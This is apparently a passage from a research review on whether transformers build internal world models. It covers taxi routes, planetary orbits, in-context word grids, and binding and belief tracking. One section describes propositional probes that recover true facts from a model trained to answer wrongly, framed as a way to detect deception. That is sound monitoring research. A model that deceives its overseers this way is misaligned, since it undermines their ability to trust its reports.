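The routes behind the reconstructed map often produce a weak signal. Their destinations are typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training rides. Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal is especially weak after the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the longer ones, but more than half of the illegal moves occur in them. Just replacing the destination token with one for a more distant destination usually weakened the signal. Beckmann and colleagues do not know what purpose this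 weakening could serve.

Even on these difficult rides, the taxi reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal move only 8.5% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what they found in the activations just before each one. To test whether noise among the intersection directions caused the illegal moves, they removed it and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell.

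| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves (%) | Illegal probability removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An overlapping wrong intersection is strongest | 25 | 80 |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others add illegal moves | 24 | 90 |
| An unrelated wrong intersection is strongest | 29 | 63 |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, with much noise | 16 | 74 |

Random edits of the same size had much less effect. The opposite experiment used cases where the model had located the taxi correctly. Weakening the signal and adding noise then made the model produce illegal moves.

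Many confusions do no immediate harm, because the model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. If it confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn is still legal, and its memory of recent positions may correct the error before the turn after that. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that, for 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. Baumgartner and colleagues found similar clusters in the last layers of their random-walk model on a 4×4 grid, where corner, edge and central cells separated according to the available moves.

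This grouping helps the model, and it also helps explain why next-token accuracy is a poor test. A model that confuses intersections within a group will still predict legal turns, just as the Connect-4 guesser predicts legal moves on a half-empty board. In a 2025 study that also covers planetary orbits, Vafa and three colleagues found this kind of grouping in other models and saw it as a weakness. Beckmann and colleagues see it as compatible with an accurate map and partly protective. But the groups formed during training before the model could distinguish individual intersections, so they probably arose first as a simple way to predict legal turns.

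### What reinforcing the true position repairs

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal move (%) | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| Successful rides with 75% adversarial detours (%) | 63.1 | 71.9 |
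| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit eliminates about two-thirds of the failures on long rides, a third of those in the compression test, and only a quarter of those on detours. This is good evidence that the later layers can use the map when they receive a clear position, but position errors at this layer do not explain all the failures. The model also could not make this edit on its own, because the researchers calculate the true position from the list of moves and the real map.

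They also reinterpret the compression test. The activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. The result depended on how difficult the rest of the ride was. When they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest. At the farthest distance, a pair has to pass about 30 continuations of 85 moves each, or some 2,500 tokens in total, so even rare errors are enough to make it fail.

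This does not make the test wrong, because Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by the continuations a model accepts, and the random-walk model still fails by that definition. How the taxi reached an intersection should be irrelevant, but it also affects the model's later errors. The reanalysis refutes the further inference that incoherent routes must come from an incoherent internal map. The cause matters little to someone who needs directions, because they cannot use a route with an illegal turn either way.

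The reanalysis also does not achieve what Vafa and colleagues first hoped to do, which was to obtain a city map from lists of directions without surveying any streets. Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to label the activations and find the directions in them that correspond to intersections. They also edited the taxi's location but did not try to close or add a street, so it is unknown whether an edit could change the map itself.

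A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, the smaller random-walk model scored 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on real streets, presumably because it accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes. The score is informative only for models that already navigate reasonably well.

### Models trained on shortest paths

The original verdict fits the other two taxi models much better. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three:

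| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded (%) | 12.7 | 17.1 | 99.6 |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works (%) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 94.0 |
| Next intersections identified by probes (%) | 23.5 | 12.2 | 89.2 |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves (%) | 18.1 | 22.3 | 99.4 |
| Typical error when steering by the compass (degrees) | 25.8 | 23.2 | 18.1 |

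The 12.7% figure somewhat understates how much can be read from the shortest-path model, because it depends on difference-in-means directions and requires 90% accuracy at each intersection. In a separate comparison on this model, trained probes identified the position 92.3% of the time and difference-in-means directions only 53.9%. Yet teleportation with the probes' directions worked less often, in 20.5% of scenes instead of 35.5%. Much of the information is present, but the model does not seem to use it as a consistent position on a map. The compass works fairly well in both models, which helps explain how they can produce good routes without a good map.

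Neither more data nor a larger model can explain the advantage of random walks over noisy shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues' two models are the same size, and the noisy-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Random walks cover the streets more evenly and reach each intersection by many more routes, so a model gains more by keeping track of position. Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar contrast on their small grids. Their random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on grids larger than those it had trained on. A model trained to find shortest paths after complete tours of the grid found only 3.6% of paths between opposite edges of a larger grid. Further training on random-walk prompts raised this to 78%, although the model still relied on the direction tokens.

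### Training a model to predict its own next state

Changing the training objective is another possible remedy. An ordinary transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so nothing forces it to summarise a ride in one compact state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network p during training. From the transformer's last-layer activation h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, it predicts the next activation:

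ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1}).

The training loss then has three parts,

L = L_token + λ₁ · d(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂ · D,

where L_token is the usual error in predicting the next token, d measures the difference between the actual and the predicted activation, and D measures the difference between the token probabilities they produce. The small network is not needed once training is over.

With perfect training, this forces the activation h_t to be a belief state, which contains everything in the past relevant to the future. h_t determines the probabilities of the next token, h_t and that token together determine the next activation, and so on to the end of the sequence, without going back to earlier tokens. Teoh and colleagues proved this, then tested the method on Manhattan random walks, along with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once.

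| Measure | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes (%) | 97.0 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours (%) | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Effective dimensions of the activations | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Next-latent prediction and multi-token prediction achieve the same gain on detours, but only next-latent prediction achieves the higher compression score.

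Beckmann and colleagues' measurements on these models suggest a similarly modest benefit. With next-latent prediction, probes could identify 94.8% of next intersections, up from 81.9%, and a wrong intersection became strongest at 0.24% of steps, down from 0.56%. But success on adversarial detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, and compression from 0.523 to 0.556. Even with ordinary training, the smaller network did better on detours than the original large one, perhaps because it was trained for longer.

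Better training objectives do not fix models trained only on shortest paths. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that multi-token prediction can make a model learn connections that do not exist. If the training data contain only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, C and D both lead to E. In a small linear model, learning to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D, though no route contained it. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the model to match its predictions to the activations it later computes on the real route. On Manhattan shortest paths, their best version raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143, and the success rate with detours on 1% of moves from 69.2% to 73.3%. Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model had reached 0.50 and 99% with ordinary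 training.

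## Using a learned state for a new task, in planetary orbits and in graphs given in a prompt

Most experiments so far tested a model on the task it was trained for, such as choosing the next move in Othello or the next turn of a taxi. A representation of the world should also help with other questions about that world. Someone who can see an Othello board can say which player has more discs without having practised that question. Researchers have tested whether models can reuse a state this way by training them further on small new tasks, or by describing a new world in the prompt and asking about it.

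### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. The researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small data set and check whether it extrapolates as if it organised its inputs by their true state. Despite being called a probe, the test does not read the model's activations.

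One of their tasks resembles the cart on its strip. Each token moves a marker one square right, one square left, or not at all, and the marker starts on square 1. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different data sets. If m_D is the function that the model learns from data set D, the two scores are

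respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) for inputs x and x′ in the same state,

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) for inputs in different states.

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The second is necessary because a model could get a perfect first score by giving every input the same label.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model learned to predict orbits very accurately. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

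In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of this state and compared it with an "oracle" that received the state directly. The model often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times from an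 oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because all five samples were drawn at random from the same test set and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. The experiment still shows that the model did not learn the force law from data that were enough for the oracle.

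### States with the same permitted moves

The researchers applied the probe to several kinds of network. The table compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that carries a running summary from token to token. The untrained networks had random weights before fine-tuning.

| Network | Strip of five squares, respects state | Strip, distinguishes state | Othello, respects state | Othello, distinguishes state |
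|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the strip, pretraining made both networks better at treating sequences that end on the same square alike, but the transformer still did much worse than the LSTM. In Othello, the pretrained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards.

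To find out what the models relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues sorted pairs of different states by whether both states permitted the same next moves. On the strip, for example, squares 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same moves. The pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five kinds of network showed this kind of gap in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole Othello board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

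This grouping occurs because training on next-token prediction rewards a model for separating states only when their continuations differ. The grouping is partial, since a score of 0.46 means that the transformer still treated many boards with the same legal moves differently. The taxi model also gives intersections with the same legal moves similar directions, but it represents almost every intersection separately.

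### What fine-tuning can and cannot reveal

The state may be present even when a model does poorly on the probe. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their Othello models on three ordinary questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edge. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

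One likely reason is that the probe labels boards at random, so two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. A model that represents each disc along its own direction can easily learn to count discs, but that representation helps it little with learning arbitrary labels. The model could also base its answers on other information in its activations, such as the order of the moves. The Othello test used only openings of up to ten moves, and its scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing states rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

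Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores learn the three board questions better, but they give the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are negative, from about −0.48 for accuracy on the first question to −0.96 on the third, so higher probe scores went with worse performance across these ten networks. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, so the result is not good evidence for the opposite claim either.

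The inductive bias probe has an advantage over linear probes, which do not show what a model will rely on in a new task. Linear probes can also miss a state coded in an unexpected way, as happened in Othello, where the model coded pieces as "mine" and "yours". The inductive bias probe depends only on which inputs share a state, however the model codes it. But it measures behaviour, and Beckmann and colleagues argue from the taxi model that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The orbit model could extrapolate poorly because it lacks the state, or because fine-tuning did not connect the state to the new output.

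### Ellipses or forces

Other training choices may produce a more Newtonian model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin's token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the published orbit model, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. On a simpler task with waves in one dimension, the error followed

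1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by about 2.5, so the network needs more than twice the data to compensate.

This cannot be the whole explanation. The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly, so precise coordinates must have been available to it in some form, even if a linear probe on the token vectors could not recover them. Liu and colleagues themselves found that removing the bins was not enough. They gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up over a long prediction. This transformer predicted orbits better than the models with bins, but still had no precise representation of the force.

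The remaining factor was how many past positions the model could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are therefore enough. With a hundred, a model can instead do what Kepler did, which is to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

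| Positions the model can use | Force (R²) | Parameters of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the long context made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The goal of accurate prediction therefore does not favor using forces over ellipses when a model can use either.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks, because a model that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the force. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, two of which are the input and the third the output. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the model could learn how the force depends on distance but not how it depends on mass. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not edit the models' representations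 of the force or the ellipse, so it is unknown whether the models use these quantities. It is also unknown whether the Newtonian model would do better on new tasks.

### A random walk that rearranges words

The orbit model learned its world over a long period of training, but a language model can also pick up a new arrangement from a single prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid. They generated a list of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, then gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, without mentioning the grid.

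The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. The model sometimes kept its earlier associations. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a new circular order, the usual order still dominated the first two components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth.

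To measure the fit, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

summed over all pairs of neighbouring words, where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose three words form a line, fig–lime–plum, and each has a single number as its activation. The values 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, while 0, 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. In Llama, it reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming valid next words.

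Park and colleagues also tried editing the state. They changed the current word's activation so that its first two or three principal components matched those of another word, then checked whether the most probable next word was a neighbour of that other word.

| Edit | Ring (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61 | 57 |
| Three components | 77 | 68 |
| Random vector | 17 | 16 |
| No edit | 20 | 17 |

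The layout therefore affects the next word, although the researchers describe the edit as rudimentary and the evidence as preliminary.

### Copying or inferring the graph

The model might not need a map of the whole grid to continue the walk. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) recounts an objection by Andy Arditi, who identified attention heads in the same model that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. If the walk is long enough, these induction heads can supply valid neighbours without such a map. The edit doesn't rule this out, because making one word's activation resemble another's could also make the model look up the other word's neighbours.

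The layout could then be a by-product. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory in which the layout arises because language models generally tend towards "low-frequency" representations, meaning ones that change little between neighbouring words. This tendency could produce a readable map whether or not later parts of the model used it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying and inference operate together. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring made of the same 16 words and found both layouts in the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They also computed the difference between the average activations in grid and ring prompts. Adding this difference to the activations in a ring prompt produced 45% of the full shift towards the grid's neighbours, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost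 no effect. Like the edits that switched between Othello variants, this changes the model's predictions for the next step while leaving the current position the same.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They copied late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, and the model became more likely to predict grid neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt. But those neighbours could have appeared together in the grid prompt, so the copied activations may already have contained the induction heads' output.

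### Questions that need the layout

A question that copying cannot answer is a better test of whether the model uses the layout. Suppose the words form this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | fig | lime | plum |
| **Row 2** | pear | date | kiwi |
| **Row 3** | melon | grape | berry |

The prompt contains a walk, such as "fig, lime, date, kiwi, plum", followed by two examples, fig → plum and pear → kiwi. The model must then give the word that goes with "melon". The answer is "berry", two steps to the right, but no walk goes directly from "melon" to "berry".

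Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four open models on tasks of this kind (three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2). All four had formed representations of the layout. Yet their accuracy on two-step questions peaked at about 40%, on a 4×4 grid, and was generally lower on larger grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75%, so these models could often infer the rule when the map was explicit.

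The layout was clearer in the model's activations for the words of the walk than in its activations for the same words later in the examples. This suggests that the model built a map from the walk, but that much of the map was missing where it was needed to answer the question.

The models continued a walk reliably when they had to name the next word immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although the layout in their activations was just as good. This would be expected if the immediate answers came largely from induction heads, because after the formatting tokens the latest token is no longer a word from the walk.

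Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if it is readable but has no causal effect on the response. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they compared accuracy and activations without editing the layout. They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps. These models did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

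### Demonstrations from other worlds

Putting complete worked problems before the question can improve the result, as Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Each worked problem had its own walk, examples and answer, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer from it. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. It also rose when the worked problems came from graphs of a different shape. With 32 worked problems, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% without writing out any reasoning.

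Much of the improvement came from elimination. In a 4×4 grid, the six examples and the question already use 13 of the 16 words, none of which can be the answer. Demonstrations teach the model to choose among the other three. Shuffling the walk in the question barely reduced accuracy for the smaller Qwen3 models, so most of their gain did not require the layout. But elimination cannot explain everything, because models that chose one of the three remaining words were right more than a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.1-Terra and other closed models did much worse with a shuffled walk.

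To see what happened to the layout, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that maps each word's activation h to a few coordinates, z = Wᵀh, and predicts whether two words u and v are neighbours from the distance between them:

p(u, v) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where σ converts a score into a probability and β sets the threshold. In the Qwen3 models, the probe worked about equally well with any number of demonstrations, so these did not make the layout more readable. But probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The words had kept their relative positions while the map had moved to a different subspace.

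### Erasing the map

The researchers then erased the map to test whether the model used it. If Π projects a vector onto the subspace that the probe reads, and h̄ is the average activation over all the words in the walk, the edit is

h ← h − Π(h − h̄).

Suppose three words have the activations (1, 4), (2, 7) and (3, 1), and the map lies along the first number. The first numbers average 2, so the edit produces (2, 4), (2, 7) and (2, 1). The words still differ in their second number, but they now share a position on the map. A single edit leaves some information about the graph elsewhere, so the researchers retrained the probe and repeated the procedure 20 times.

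Any edit of this size might disrupt the model, so a control edit removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, perpendicular to the map, and was scaled to move each word as far as the original edit did. The table shows how much each edit reduced the log probability of the correct answer on the 4×4 grid. A reduction of 0.1 lowers the probability by about 10%.

| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random control, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random control, 16 demonstrations |
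|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the map did less damage than the control in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and graph. With 16 demonstrations, it did more damage than the control in nine of them. Adding the demonstrations increased the effect of erasing the map, relative to the control, in all 15 combinations, and significantly in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead the model to use the map more, though still only partly.

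This conclusion depends on the comparison with the control. In absolute terms, erasing the map did more damage with demonstrations in only eight of the 15 combinations, while the random edit did less damage in all 15. Demonstrations made the models more robust to random changes, but did not increase their robustness to losing the map by as much. This is consistent with the models using the map more when given demonstrations, but the effect is small, and the control does not test whether removing some other useful subspace would have done as much damage.

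Two further measurements support the conclusion. With demonstrations, the words in the examples matched the layout more closely, which somewhat reduces the weakness that Lepori and colleagues had found. The middle and later layers also attended more to the walk and less to the examples when the model chose its answer.

These experiments add another explanation for a failed edit. The edit may use the wrong direction, or other copies of the information may undo it, but it may also correctly change a state that the model does not use for the task. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could first try the edit on a task where it changes the model's output. For example, moving a word on the grid changes which next word the model predicts. If the same edit left the answer to a two-step question unchanged, the direction would probably not be the problem, and the researcher could look for what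 prevents the model from using the map to answer that question.

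## Tracking objects and people's beliefs described in a text

Continuing a story requires some of the same information as playing a game. After someone empties a beaker, nobody can pour from it in the next sentence. But unlike a list of Othello moves, ordinary text contains the names of objects and often their locations, so a model could answer many questions by finding the relevant sentence. Where an edit has to be made depends on whether the model keeps a running record of the situation or gathers the facts only when it needs them.

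### Beakers and rooms

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examined this question experimentally a year before the Othello work. The researchers used BART and T5, in which an encoder reads the whole text at once and a decoder then writes the continuation. Both models had already learned from ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further to continue two kinds of text. One kind gave the contents of several beakers, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from a text game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

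Linear probes then predicted the final state of each object. For a beaker, the probe used only the activations at the words describing the beaker's initial contents. In an encoder, these activations can include information from later sentences, so they may reflect what the beaker contains at the end. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for T5.

| Source of the reading | One beaker | All beakers | One object in a room | Whole room |
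|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with further training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without it | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The evidence for beakers is modest. The probe did only 13 percentage points better than assuming that nothing had changed, and it got every beaker right in about one text in seven. The results for rooms are stronger, although always guessing an object's most common state was right 81.8% of the time. T5 did nearly as well on single objects without the further training, so most of the information came from the original training on ordinary text.

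For the edit, Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts that began with the same beakers. The first ended with beaker 1 being drained, and the second with beaker 2 being drained. They ran the encoder on both texts and replaced the activations for beaker 2's description in the first with those from the second. The decoder then received activations that should represent both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described.

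After the edit, T5's next instruction was compatible with both beakers being empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% without it. BART's figure rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. For beaker 2 alone, the edit was almost as effective in T5 as the sentence it replaced. T5's instruction was compatible with that beaker being empty 84.5% of the time after the edit, and 87.2% of the time when the text actually said that someone had drained it.

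Millière and Buckner call this "tentative evidence" for an approximate representation, which seems fair because the edit replaced whole activation vectors, not just the information about the beaker's state. In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a model trained with added descriptions of the true state was better than one trained on text alone, both at predicting the beakers' contents and at modelling the text.

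### Which person lives in which city

A more precise edit would leave each object's description alone and change only which description belongs to which object. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) presents a way to do this in LLaMA 30B, which processes text from left to right. In one of the paper's example texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to represent both names and both countries, and also that Bob goes with Thailand.

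They propose that the model gives each pair a number k and adds a corresponding vector to the activations of both members:

activation of a person = f(person) + p(k),

activation of a country = g(country) + q(k).

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's number. Feng and Steinhardt call these added vectors binding vectors. They estimated the difference q(2) − q(1) by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activations for "France" and subtracted it from those for "Thailand". This swaps the countries' numbers without changing the text. They did the same for the people.

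| Edit | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Expected city for Bob | Original answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Bangkok | 100 |
| Swap the countries' numbers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Paris | 3 |
| Swap the people's numbers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Paris | 1 |
| Swap both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Bangkok | 99 |

The last row is strong evidence that the edits change the pairing. If each edit had only damaged the model, making both would not have restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. To produce the swapped answer, the model also has to combine the edited pairing with a stored fact, since the text never mentions Paris.

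Binding vectors appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families that Feng and Steinhardt tested, and the edits were more reliable in larger models. Vectors from one kind of text often worked in another. In a task that matched three people to three countries, vectors from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 31% for random vectors, which is close to chance. However, one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

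*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other ways a model can find the answer. The model can look for the group that contains the word "Bob" instead of using the group's position in the text, or it can follow a pointer directly to the answer word. These two methods may work against an edit that changes only the position signal.

### Reading facts when the answer is wrong

Binding vectors also make it possible to read complete facts from the activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Their model was Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. One set of linear probes identifies the names, countries, jobs and foods. A second step then assigns each of these attributes to the person whose activation z is most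 similar to the attribute's activation, according to

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t,

where U contains 50 directions that carry the binding information, out of a possible 5,120, and S gives their weights.

They scored the resulting list of facts with the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the list and the correct answer divided by the number in either. If there are six true facts and the list contains five of them plus one wrong one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. They trained the probes on simple template sentences and compared them with asking the model directly.

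| Text and condition | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The misleading instruction did not affect the probes' readings, which shows that it changed how the model answered without changing the model's record of the text. The last row is more relevant to detecting deception, because the researchers had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes still recovered most of the facts from that model.

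However, the probes got all six facts right in just 55% of the short stories and only 9% of the Spanish ones after the harmful training. They also had trouble with more than two people, because the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

One test of gender bias used texts that stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers and the probes were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes' accuracy fell less. Feng and colleagues infer that bias enters when the model pairs people with their attributes and again when it answers, so a probe can avoid only the bias from the answering step.

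### What each character believes

People in stories can be wrong, so a model may also need to represent what each of them believes. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories where someone moves an object while its owner is away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used such stories. Linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models decoded the protagonist's belief separately from the truth.

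*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 3 70B answers questions about characters' beliefs. In a story like those used in the paper, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee". If the question is what Bob believes it contains, the answer is "unknown".

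The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. Two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks, then lead to the answer:

1. The token "coffee" holds copies of the marks for the second character and the second object. The question about Carla's cup brings the same marks to the last token. An attention head matches them and retrieves "second drink".
2. Another attention head uses "second drink" to find the token "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

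To test this, Prakash and colleagues made another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the last token's activation from that story into the original one, one layer at a time. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", and copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". "Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so the activation copied between layers 34 and 52 cannot have contained a finished answer. It must have contained something like "first drink", which picks out beer in the original story.

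Changing only the marks on the characters and objects had no effect, because the new marks spread to both the drinks and the question and still matched. The answer switched to the other drink only when the researchers also held the activations at the drink tokens fixed.

A third lookback occurs when the text says that Bob can see what Carla does, which should change his belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a version where he cannot see her and copied in activations from a version where he can. Copying only the activations at the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying only those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. Editing one end of a lookback can therefore fail because the other end still matches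 the original text.

The main experiments used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, all with two characters and nearly the same wording. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, and on another set of stories.

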